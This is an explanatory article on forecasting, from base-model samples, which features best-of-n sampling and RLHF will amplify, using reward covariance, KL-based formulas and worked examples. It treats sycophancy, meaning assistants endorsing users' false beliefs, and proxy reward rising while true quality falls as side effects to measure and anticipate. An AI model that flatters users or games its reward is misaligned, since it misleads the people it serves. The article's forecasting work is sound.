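# Forecasting which features best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning will amplify, from samples of the base model

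## What is being forecast, and from what

A language model trained on large amounts of text can answer a question in many ways. As the last step in turning it into a chat assistant, developers usually grade its answers with a second model, the reward model, and use an optimization procedure to make high-graded answers more common. This can also make answers longer, more heavily formatted with headers and bullet points, or more likely to agree with what the user already believes. A relation from statistical physics and evolutionary biology can be used to forecast such side effects from answers the model gives before it is optimized.

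Suppose a team that runs an assistant has built a better reward model and wants to know, before switching to it, whether answers will become longer or more flattering. The team could test this with a full run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that a run takes hundreds of GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialized processor), so teams judge most such changes on short runs or skip the test. The paper proposes a method that uses less compute. The team has its current model write about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, scores every answer with the old and the new reward model, and checks which properties of the answers correlate with the difference in score. In the paper's experiments, sampling, scoring and training the reward models took under 100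 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,950 for the RLHF runs.

Wang and colleagues tried three improved reward models, and length and formatting increased under all of them, as the researchers had forecast. The team therefore can't assume that a better reward model will prevent long answers.

### Policies, features and rewards

A language model writes a response piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from probabilities it computes. Every possible response to a given prompt therefore has some probability. These probabilities together are the model's policy, and the policy before optimization is the base policy. For the team above, the base policy is the assistant as it stands today, whatever training it has already had.

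A feature is any measurable property of a response, such as its word count or number of headers. Flattery is a little harder to measure. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and score a response 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average score over many responses is the rate at which the model endorses users' false beliefs.

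A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers commonly train it on pairs of responses where people have marked the one they prefer, so the score reflects those people's tastes as well as the quality of the response.

There are two common ways to optimize against the number. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward; the model itself stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process can end in strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The quantity to maximize becomes

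average reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The weight β sets the penalty subtracted from the reward for each nat, so a small β allows the policy to change more to increase reward. Larger n, smaller β and more training steps all increase optimization pressure.

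### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the base policy can give only four responses, each with probability one quarter.

| Response | Words | Endorses the false belief | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 400 | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 250 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

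The variance of a quantity is its average squared difference from its mean, which is 1.25 for the reward. The covariance of a feature with the reward is the average, over all responses, of the feature's difference from its mean multiplied by the reward's difference from its mean. For length the products are 225, −25, −25 and 225, so the covariance is 100. For flattery they are −0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, so it is −0.25. Longer responses in this table tend to score higher and flattering ones lower, although the flattering response B scores fairly well. For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance is positive exactly when responses with the feature have a higher average reward than responses without it.

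Under best-of-two sampling, D is selected with probability 7/16, since it wins whenever it appears in either draw. B is selected with probability 5/16, C with 3/16 and A with 1/16. The mean length rises from 250 words to 300, and the rate of flattery falls from 50% to 37.5%. Both features change in the directions predicted by their covariances. The KL divergence of the new response distribution from the original is 0.17 nats.

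With many prompts, the covariance has to be computed within each prompt and then averaged, because best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, and the penalized optimum of reinforcement learning likewise reweights each prompt's responses separately. Pooling samples from different prompts can give a different result. For example, a request for an essay draws long answers, and a question about a capital city draws short ones. If essays also score higher, length and reward will rise together across the pooled samples, even if shorter essays score higher than longer ones.

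### The forecasting problem

The inputs are a set of prompts, a number of responses to each drawn from the base policy, the reward of every response, and the value of every feature of interest. The forecaster also knows the planned pressure, such as n or β. Samples from the optimized model are off limits, because it doesn't exist yet. The output is, for each feature, the sign and the size of the change in its mean. Under weak pressure the forecast takes the form

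change in mean feature ≈ κ × within-prompt covariance of feature and reward,

where κ, the response coefficient, depends on the method and on how hard it pushes. It follows from a short calculation with the reweighted probabilities. For a team that is replacing one reward model with another, the difference between the two scores goes in place of the reward, and the forecast is of how a run with the new model will differ from a run with the old one.

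The inputs limit the forecast in two ways. A feature that occurs once in ten thousand responses will probably be missing from a few thousand samples, and its estimated covariance with reward will then be zero, however the reward model would have scored it. Someone also has to think of measuring the feature. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes models that mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often. The company removed a "goblin-affine" reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the root cause. Goblin mentions are easy to count in a batch of samples, but few people would have thought to count them.

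A trusted measure of quality can also serve as a feature. Wang and colleagues use the scores of stronger judges this way, which lets them forecast whether quality will rise or fall without guessing which behaviors will cause the change.

### Where the relation comes from

Small particles floating in a liquid move constantly because molecules keep hitting them from all sides. If the particles are charged and an experimenter switches on an electric field, they also drift, and collisions with the same molecules slow the drift. Ryogo Kubo's *The fluctuation-dissipation theorem* (1966) uses this example to introduce a general result, that a system's response to a small outside force follows from its fluctuations without the force. Einstein had found the special case for particles in 1905. The drift speed equals the force times the diffusion constant (how fast the particles spread when left alone),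 divided by kT, the temperature in units of energy. At the same temperature and under the same force, particles that spread twice as fast will drift twice as fast, and the experimenter can calculate this before switching on the field.

In the biological version, Price (1970) showed in *Selection and Covariance* that selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, divided by the mean number of offspring. He noted that the formula also applies outside genetics, for example to a course that students with higher IQs are more likely to pass. Suppose half the class has an IQ of 95 and passes half the time, while the other half has an IQ of 105 and always passes. The covariance between passing and IQ is 1.25 and the mean pass rate is 0.75, so the graduates average 1.67 points more than the entrants, although no student's IQ changed.

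Breeders use a similar rule, the breeder's equation, R = h²S. In an example from Macmillan's *Genetically Variable Traits Change in Response to Selection*, a herd averages 80 liters of milk and the farmer breeds only from cows that average 120. The difference of 40 liters is the selection differential, S. The heritability, h², is the share of such a difference that passes to offspring. If it is 0.25, the expected gain in the next generation, R, is 10 liters. Walsh and Lynch explain in their textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* that the selection differential is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness.

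### Temperature, force and fitness in a language model

The optimal policy under the penalized objective multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This operation is called exponential tilting, and θ = 1/β is the strength of the tilt. (Shapira and colleagues write β for what is θ here, so their formulas need converting.) In physics, a small force changes the probabilities of a system at temperature T in the same way, with kT in place of β and the energy that the force contributes in place of the reward. β therefore corresponds to temperature in the physical sense. The "temperature" setting that controls how random a language model's sampling is is a different quantity, and changing it changes the base policy.

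Fitness is the factor by which a response's share grows. In the best-of-two example, D went from 4/16 to 7/16, a fitness of 1.75, and A went from 4/16 to 1/16, a fitness of 0.25. The covariance of these fitnesses with length is 50 words, exactly the rise in the mean, as Price's equation requires. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity, true by definition of its terms, and not a prediction of what a population will do. Biologists often have to wait and count an animal's offspring to learn its fitness. For a language model, the reward is available in advance and determines the fitness under best-of-n or an exact tilt, so we can use the equation to forecast. Inheritance is also simpler for a language model. Calves inherit only part of the advantage for which a farmer selected their parents, but a 400-word response is still 400 words long when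 it becomes more common.

The comparison with physics is loose, even though the formulas match. Kubo's theorem concerns a system in thermal equilibrium, constantly exchanging energy with its surroundings. A language model's "fluctuations" are differences between random draws from fixed probabilities, and β is a setting that an engineer chooses. This doesn't matter for an exact tilt, because the covariance formula then follows from algebra alone. But real training approaches the tilted policy gradually and may stop well short of it. Early in a run, as Wang and colleagues point out, κ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps and doesn't involve β. The temperature interpretation therefore fits the end of training better than the beginning. All prompts also share one set of parameters, so an update made for one prompt can make a response to another more common, whatever that response's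 own reward.

### Direction, size and duration

"The shift can be forecast" could mean several things, and they are not equally hard to defend.

The most modest forecast is that a feature will rise if its within-prompt covariance with the reward is positive and fall if it is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for the tilted policy. If the averaged covariance is positive, the feature's mean is guaranteed to be higher than under the base policy as long as the pressure stays below some threshold. The theorem does not give a value for that threshold. Even so, knowing the direction alone would let the team with the new reward model decide on a length penalty before training instead of after.

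Forecasting the size of a change accurately also requires a small tilt and a good estimate of κ. In the four-response example, the formula predicts that a tilt of θ = 0.1 will add 0.1 × 100 = 10 words to the mean, and the exact increase is 9.98. At θ = 3 it predicts 300 extra words, for a mean of 550, even though the longest response has only 400. The exact mean is 390, so the formula gets the direction right but the size badly wrong. Outside toy examples, κ is also uncertain, because nobody knows in advance how close a run will come to its optimum. Wang and colleagues advise fitting one coefficient per behavior on an earlier change to the same training pipeline, which is sensible but makes the size forecast partly an extrapolation from that earlier change.

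The most ambitious claim is that a forecast made at the start of training holds through a long run. In breeding, according to Walsh (2016) in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, the genetic variances of the starting population are usually enough to predict a few generations of selection, but they have essentially no predictive power for the long-term response once gene frequencies have changed substantially. Something similar can happen to a language model. Its responses change as training proceeds, and their covariance may change too. If nearly every answer has become long, little variation in length is left to select on. Some other habit, rare at the start, may by then be common enough to matter. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend drawing fresh samples at a checkpoint partway through training and recomputing the covariance.

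## Why covariance with reward gives the first-order shift

The covariance forecast follows in a few lines of algebra from a formula for the best policy under the penalized objective. For a single prompt, π₀(y) is the probability that the base policy gives response y, π(y) is the probability that some new policy gives it, and r(y) is the reward for y.

### The best policy under the penalty

Written out, the quantity to maximize is

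J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. Since θ = 1/β, the reward r(y) equals β log exp(θr(y)), so it fits inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(θr(y)))].

The bottom of that fraction would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Call its sum Z, which is also the average of exp(θr) over the base policy's responses. Dividing by Z gives the tilted policy,

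π_θ(y) = π₀(y) exp(θr(y)) / Z,

and substituting it back leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_θ).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best choice is therefore π = π_θ, which gives the maximum value, β log Z.

Under this formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses changes by a factor of exp(θ × difference in reward). In the Great Wall example, A and D start out equally likely, but D scores 3 points more, so at θ = 0.5 it becomes about 4.5 times as likely as A. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. A response that the base policy never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its reward.

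Shapira and colleagues credit the formula to Todorov's 2006 work on Markov decision problems and to a 2010 paper by Peters and colleagues. Jiao, Chen and Li prove it line by line in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025). They note that Ziegler and colleagues had already recognized the tilt in 2019, in early work on training language models from human preferences. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents and notes that it is the standard argument behind variational inference, a family of methods for approximating a complicated distribution with a simpler one.

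*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update in which the base policy is the prior, exp(θr) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. For example, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the tilted policy is the base policy conditioned on the response being inoffensive. Without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

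The Bayesian reading helps with forecasting mainly because it separates the target of training from the search for it. The base policy and the reward determine the target, so a forecaster can write it down before training starts, though a real run may stop short of it.

### From the tilted policy to a covariance

Let f be any feature, and write E₀ for an average over the base policy's responses and E_θ for an average over the tilted policy's. The formula for π_θ gives

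E_θ[f] = E₀[f exp(θr)] / E₀[exp(θr)].

Now subtract the old mean, E₀[f], and put everything over the common denominator. The top becomes E₀[f exp(θr)] − E₀[f] E₀[exp(θr)], which is the definition of a covariance. So

E_θ[f] − E₀[f] = Cov₀(f, exp(θr)) / E₀[exp(θr)].

Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded feature and any positive θ. It is Price's equation with exp(θr)/Z as the fitness of a response, and it is exact even when θ is large. A forecaster could therefore skip the approximation and estimate both averages from base samples. This works well for small θ, but for large θ a few of the highest-scoring samples dominate both averages and make the estimate unreliable.

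For small θ, exp(θr) is close to 1 + θr. The 1 is a constant and has no covariance with anything, and the denominator is close to 1. What remains is

shift in f ≈ θ × Cov₀(f, r).

This is the linear-response formula. The response coefficient κ is θ, or 1/β. The neglected terms are of order θ², so the forecast becomes less accurate under strong selection.

For a yes-or-no feature that a share p of responses have, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in mean reward between responses with the feature and responses without it. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature in half of the responses and 0.0475 for one in 5% of them, so the same reward gap shifts the common feature's share by about five times as many percentage points. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reward model that rewards agreement can amplify flattery very little if the base model is confident of the facts and gives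 the same answer whatever the user believes, because p(1 − p) is then near zero.

### Several features at once

Developers often want to know what a bonus or penalty on one feature will do to the others. The quantity log E₀[exp(θr)], which is log Z from the derivation above, answers this as well. Suppose the reward gains a bonus b₁ for each unit of feature f₁, a bonus b₂ for each unit of f₂, and so on. Define

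Φ = β log E₀[exp(θ(r + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …))].

Differentiating Φ with respect to the bonus b_k brings down a factor f_k inside the average and divides by the normalizer, which gives E_θ[f_k], the mean of the feature under the tilted policy. Differentiating again, with respect to b_j, gives θ × Cov_θ(f_k, f_j). Φ is the highest value of the penalized objective, and Wang and colleagues call it the profit function, by analogy with the theory of the firm. By Hotelling's lemma (1932), the derivative of a firm's maximum profit with respect to a good's price is the quantity of that good the firm supplies.

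The same differentiation with θ as the variable gives a rule that holds at every strength:

rate of change of E_θ[f] as θ grows = Cov_θ(f, r).

This covariance is under the policy at that θ. The linear forecast extends the initial slope in a straight line, so it is wrong to the extent that the covariance changes along the way.

The second derivatives form the response matrix, which has one row and one column per feature. Its entry for features k and j is the change in the mean of f_k per unit of bonus on f_j. To first order, this entry is θ times the covariance of f_k and f_j under the base policy.

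In the Great Wall example, length has a variance of 12,500, flattery has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −50, because the two flattering responses are the short ones. At θ = 0.1, a bonus of 1 for flattery should raise the rate of flattery by 2.5 percentage points and shorten the average response by 5 words. A bonus of 0.01 per word should lengthen the average response by 12.5 words and lower the rate of flattery by 5 percentage points. These changes add to any caused by the existing reward.

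Each diagonal entry of the matrix, which gives a feature's response to its own bonus, is θ times a variance, so at the optimum a bonus can never lower the feature's average. The matrix is also symmetric, because the covariance of f_k with f_j equals the covariance of f_j with f_k. So if rewarding length reduces flattery, rewarding flattery must reduce length by the same amount per unit of bonus.

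The symmetry failed in its one direct test. Headers and list markers tend to occur together in responses to the same prompt, so a higher reward for either should increase the other. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward for headers, list markers increased by 0.27 standard deviations early in training, but when they raised the reward for list markers, headers fell by 0.12. Both effects had faded by step 200.

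The researchers attribute the fall to the way their reward model combines the two features. Headers and lists act as substitutes in that model, since deleting both from a response lowers the score by 2.4 times the sum of the drops from deleting each alone. Headers therefore add less to a response that already has plenty of lists, whereas the matrix is based on the assumption that each feature earns a fixed bonus regardless of the rest. This explanation seems plausible to me in outline, but nobody has tested it separately, and the runs were also far from the optimum to which the symmetry applies.

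For an actual edit to a reward model, the covariance with the difference in scores is safer to use than the matrix because it includes any interaction between features.

### Why the covariance must stay within a prompt

Everything so far concerned one prompt. Each prompt has its own Z, so averaging the one-prompt formula over prompts gives

shift in the overall mean of f ≈ θ × average over prompts of Cov(f, r within the prompt).

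The pooled covariance equals this average within-prompt covariance plus the covariance, across prompts, between each prompt's mean feature value and its mean reward. Optimization can't act on the second term, because the policy doesn't choose the prompts.

The extra part can be very large. In a numerical version of the earlier essay and capital-city example, both prompts are equally common and each has two equally likely responses. The essay responses are 600 words with a reward of 5 and 800 words with a reward of 4. The capital-city responses are 10 words with a reward of 2 and 30 words with a reward of 1. The shorter response to each prompt gets the higher reward, and the covariances of length with reward are −50 and −5, for an average of −27.5. The pooled covariance is +482.5. At θ = 0.1, using the pooled covariance gives a forecast of 48 extra words. Using the within-prompt average gives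 a forecast of 2.75 fewer words, which matches the exact answer to two decimals.

Pooling has a further problem when the reward model comes from human comparisons. As Shapira and colleagues note, training on pairs of responses to the same prompt determines only the differences between their scores. The reward model could add 10 points to every essay and fit the comparisons just as well. This would change the pooled covariance but not the within-prompt covariance or the optimal policy.

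### A version without β

Often nobody knows the effective θ of a run, but the distance the policy has moved is measurable. The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base policy is

KL(π_θ ‖ π₀) = θ E_θ[r] − log Z,

as one finds by putting the formula for π_θ into the definition of KL. For small θ, the mean reward E_θ[r] is about E₀[r] + θ Var(r), and log Z is about θ E₀[r] + θ² Var(r)/2. The terms with E₀[r] cancel, leaving

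KL ≈ θ² Var(r) / 2.

Solving for θ gives √(2KL) / sd(r), where sd is the standard deviation. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so sd(r) cancels when this θ goes into the linear-response formula:

shift in f ≈ corr(f, r) × sd(f) × √(2KL).

A feature's mean therefore shifts by √(2KL) times the feature's correlation with the reward, measured in the feature's own standard deviations. At a KL of 0.02 nats, √(2KL) is 0.2, so a feature with a correlation of 0.5 shifts by 0.1 standard deviations. With many prompts, the variances and covariances are again averages of within-prompt values, and the KL is the average over prompts.

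We can check the formula against best-of-two in the Great Wall example, where the KL was 0.17 nats. Length had a correlation of 0.8 with the reward and a standard deviation of 112 words, so the formula gives about 53 extra words. The actual increase was 50. For flattery, the formula gives a fall of 13 percentage points, and the actual fall was 12.5. We should expect only approximate agreement because best-of-two isn't an exact tilt.

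### Reward and the square root of KL

If f is the reward itself, the correlation is 1 and the formula becomes

gain in reward ≈ sd(r) × √(2KL).

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows this pattern in training curves. Researchers at Anthropic trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curves were roughly straight for much of training, and they were also roughly parallel when the models shared a reward model.

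Their explanation was an informal version of the derivation above. For a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change and the KL grows with its square, so the reward is linear in the square root of the KL. They concluded that most of RLHF training stays in the region of small changes, and guessed more tentatively that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL. They used a KL weight β of only 0.001, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. How far these policies moved therefore depended more on the length of training than on β, so the version without β applies.

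The straight-line relation between reward gain and √KL is weaker evidence of a small policy change than it looks. If the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, log E₀[exp(θr)] is exactly θ E₀[r] + θ² Var(r)/2, so the gain equals sd(r) × √(2KL) however far the policy moves. Bai and colleagues write that the KL typically stayed below 100 nats. At just 25 nats, the formula puts the average reward seven standard deviations above its starting point. That is a large change, since a few thousand base samples would contain no rewards that high.

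The guess about an upper limit has held up better. Later in 2022, Korbak and colleagues still listed the square-root relation as something their Bayesian account didn't explain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, then proved that the gain is at most √(2σ²KL) if the base policy's rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning extreme rewards are at most about as common as under a normal distribution. The constant σ² bounds the tails and is at least as large as the variance. The limit applies to any policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. With somewhat heavier tails, the limit gains a term proportional to the KL itself, allowing larger rewards.

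A similar limit applies to side effects. By Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses for bounded rewards, the share of responses with any given yes-or-no feature can change by at most √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.02 nats, that is 10 percentage points, regardless of the reward model.

The square-root relation applies to the score being optimized. Mroueh recounts experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the proxy reward rose with √KL, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, while the gold reward eventually fell. The first-order formula treats the gold reward as one more feature, so it forecasts an initial rise equal to the proxy's rise times the correlation between the two rewards, with both rises measured in standard deviations. It can't forecast the later fall because it is linear.

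### A feature in 30% of answers

Suppose 30% of a model's answers end with a summary, and the reward is 1 for an answer with a summary and 0 for one without. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21, so the forecast share is 0.3 + 0.21θ. The exact share follows from the tilted policy:

0.3 exp(θ) / (0.3 exp(θ) + 0.7).

Here the feature and the reward are the same variable, so their correlation is 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.458. The version without β therefore forecasts a share of 0.3 + 0.458 × √(2KL).

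| θ | KL in nats | Forecast from θ | Forecast from KL | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 40.5% | 41.1% | 41.4% |
| 1 | 0.122 | 51% | 52.7% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 0.450 | 72% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 114% | 94.7% | 95.9% |

The forecast from θ is correct to one decimal place at θ = 0.1 and within three percentage points at θ = 1. At θ = 4 it gives 114%, which is impossible.

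The straight line is too low at first and too high from about θ = 2.7, because its slope stays at 0.21 while the true slope changes. By the slope rule, the true slope is p(1 − p), where p is the current share. It starts at 0.21, rises to 0.25 when the share reaches one half, and then falls to 0.04 at θ = 4.

The forecast from KL is much more accurate under strong optimization, because the KL also levels off as summaries become nearly universal. Here it can't exceed 1.2 nats, its value when every answer has a summary. Part of this accuracy is particular to this example, where the reward depends only on the summary. The forecaster also has to know the KL in advance. The choice of n largely determines it in best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning it usually becomes known only during the run.

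## Computing the shift under best-of-n sampling

The base policy and the reward exactly determine the effect of best-of-n sampling on any feature, for any n. The linear approximation is useful only when n exceeds the number of responses available for scoring.

### The weight on each response

Let U(y) be the reward quantile of a response y, which is the probability that a new base-policy response to the same prompt scores no higher than y. A response at the 90th percentile has U = 0.9. Assume for now that two sampled responses never get the same score.

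A given draw wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so

π_n(y) = π₀(y) × n U(y)^(n−1).

At n = 16, this factor is about 0.0005 for a median response and 13.8 for one at the 99th percentile. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses the same factor to weight updates when training a model for best-of-n and describes the result as winner-take-all.

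U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average of U^(n−1) is 1/n. Subtracting the base mean of a feature f from its new mean, n E₀[f U^(n−1)], therefore leaves a covariance:

shift in f = n × Cov₀(f, U^(n−1)).

Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded feature, and the result is exact at every n. For best-of-two, the shift is twice the covariance of the feature with the reward quantile.

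The formula is inexact when draws can tie. The Great Wall example has only four possible responses, so the same one can come up twice. For best-of-three, the formula gives 94 extra words, but the true increase is 75. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct probability that best-of-n selects a given response from a finite set with distinct rewards. It is Fⁿ − F₋ⁿ, where F is the chance that a draw scores at most as high as the response and F₋ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. For response D and n = 3, this is 1 − (3/4)³, or 37/64.

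If several responses share a score and the sampler picks among them at random, the same expression gives the probability of the whole group, and selection doesn't change the mix of responses within it. The extreme case is a pass/fail reward, such as a test of whether code runs. If 30% of responses pass, best-of-four raises the pass rate to 76%, so the mean of any feature moves by 0.46 times the difference between its mean among passing responses and its mean among failing ones. With a reward model that gives long answers finely graded scores, ties are usually too rare to matter.

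### Only the ranking counts

These formulas depend on the reward only through how it ranks the responses. Doubling every reward has no effect on best-of-n, but it doubles the effective strength of an exponential tilt. In the Great Wall example, raising D's reward from 3 to 30 leaves best-of-two unchanged but increases the covariance between length and reward from 100 to about 1,110.

The two methods can push a feature in opposite directions. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely responses with rewards of 1 to 9 and 30, and the responses scoring 1, 2 and 30 contain a joke. Responses with jokes average 11 and the others average 6, so a weak tilt makes jokes more common. Best-of-two reduces their share from 30% to 23%, because two of the three responses with jokes have the lowest rewards. At n = 4 the share rises to 35%, because the top response is selected more often. A forecast for best-of-n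 should therefore use reward quantiles, even if the forecast for reinforcement learning uses raw scores.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can lead to worse results in RLHF than a less accurate one.

The shortcut for comparing two reward models, which uses the covariance with the difference in their scores, doesn't work for best-of-n either. The team has to rank the responses under each model, compute both shifts and subtract.

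### Best-of-n as a tilt

Since U^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) log U), best-of-n with continuous rewards is itself an exponential tilt, with reward log U and strength θ = n − 1. This reward is much steeper at the bottom than at the top. It falls by 3.9 from the median to the first percentile, but rises by only 0.7 from the median to the best response.

Best-of-n is also close to a tilt by U itself. The average of U under the new policy is its win rate, the chance that one of its responses outscores one from the base policy. For best-of-n, the win rate is n/(n+1), or 80% at n = 4. The tilt by U has the highest win rate of any policy at the same KL divergence, and at the KL of best-of-four that maximum is 80.4%. Gui and colleagues studied the gap between the two win rates in their 2024 paper on BoNBoN, a method for training a model to imitate best-of-n. According to Beirami and colleagues' summary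 of the result, the gap is small when each response has a tiny probability.

To tilt by the original reward instead, one can make the selection random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n responses and picking one with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ). A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives back the base policy. As n grows with λ fixed, the output approaches the tilted policy with β = λ. The KL divergence between the two is at most

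log(1 + CV²/n),

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(reward/λ) divided by its mean. The error therefore shrinks like 1/n, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. Jiao and colleagues prove the same limit for bounded rewards.

A team could thus use soft best-of-n to sample responses from the target of an RLHF run before training. It works well only for mild tilts. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also gives the bound sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With 16 draws, this is 0.017 nats at λ = 1 but 2.3 nats at λ = 0.2, which is too loose to be useful. Ordinary best-of-n has no such guarantee. In the paper's example with three possible responses, it stays far from the tilted policy until n is about 50.

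### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The KL divergence is the average of log(n U^(n−1)) under the new policy. The average of log U under that policy is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The result doesn't depend on the prompt or the reward model. It is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16.

*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, states that this formula requires that no single outcome have positive probability. Language models violate this condition because they choose from a discrete set of responses. Researchers long used the formula as if it were always exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound for discrete responses. In the Great Wall example, it gives 0.19 nats for best-of-two, while the true value is 0.17.

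The error can be much larger. With two equally likely responses, the true KL can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues also show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For n = 16, a δ of 0.00002 keeps the error below 0.01 nats. Essays will usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers. For short answers, they propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the selected response.

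### Every n from one pool

Hilton and Gao describe an estimator that uses the same pool of N scored responses per prompt for every n, so a forecaster doesn't have to run best-of-n separately for each one. For a given n, it averages over all subsets of size n. If we rank the pool from 1 (lowest reward) to N, the response of rank i is the best in C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Its weight in the average is therefore C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

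1. Draw N responses to each prompt from the base policy, and record the reward and features of each.
2. Sort each prompt's responses by reward.
3. Choose an n no larger than N. Give rank N the weight n/N. Then work downward, multiplying the weight of rank i by (i−n)/(i−1) to get the weight of rank i−1.
4. If several responses tie, give each of them the average of their weights.
5. For each prompt, take the weighted sum of the feature and subtract its plain average over the pool.
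6. Average the results over prompts, and repeat from step 3 for every other n.

With N = 16 and n = 4, the top response gets a weight of 0.25, the next gets 0.2, and the bottom three get zero. For large pools the weights approach n U^(n−1)/N, so this estimator is the sample version of the exact covariance formula. It is unbiased for any pool size, unlike an estimate made by plugging estimated quantiles into a formula.

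For n up to N, this is a direct computation that doesn't assume weak pressure or require fitting a response coefficient. The remaining error comes from sampling and grows with n. With a pool like that of Wang and colleagues, which has 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, a best-of-16 estimate depends on only one response per prompt, or 200 in all. At n = 4, for a feature only weakly related to the reward, the estimate is about as precise as one from six independent selections per prompt, whereas splitting the pool into four separate groups of four would give only four selections per prompt.

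### Beyond the pool

To forecast best-of-100 from 16 responses per prompt, we need some assumption about the part of the distribution that the pool rarely reaches. The simplest is that the feature and the reward are jointly normal within each prompt. The feature then equals its mean, plus a part proportional to the reward, plus noise unrelated to the reward. Selection acts only on the part proportional to the reward, so

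shift in f = corr(f, r) × sd(f) × m_n,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For a correlation of 0.2, the shifts in standard deviations of the feature are:

| n | KL in nats | m_n | Shift | Forecast from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
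| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

If the standard deviation of length is 100 words, best-of-16 adds about 35 words and best-of-100 adds about 50. The last column uses the earlier formula, with √(2KL) in place of m_n. Its values are 6% to 10% too high because best-of-n gains slightly less reward than an exact tilt at the same KL.

The rule can hold even when rewards aren't normally distributed. Because best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank, we can replace each reward with its normal score, the value at the same quantile of a standard normal distribution. The rule then holds whenever the feature's average is linear in the normal score, which can be true even of a yes-or-no feature over a limited range. A forecaster can check this by plotting the pool's estimates for n = 1 to 16 against m_n. If they lie on a line, the shift for best-of-100 should be about 1.42 times the shift for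 best-of-16. If the plot bends, this extrapolation is unreliable, and some features even reverse direction at large n.

### Best-of-n as a stand-in for reinforcement learning

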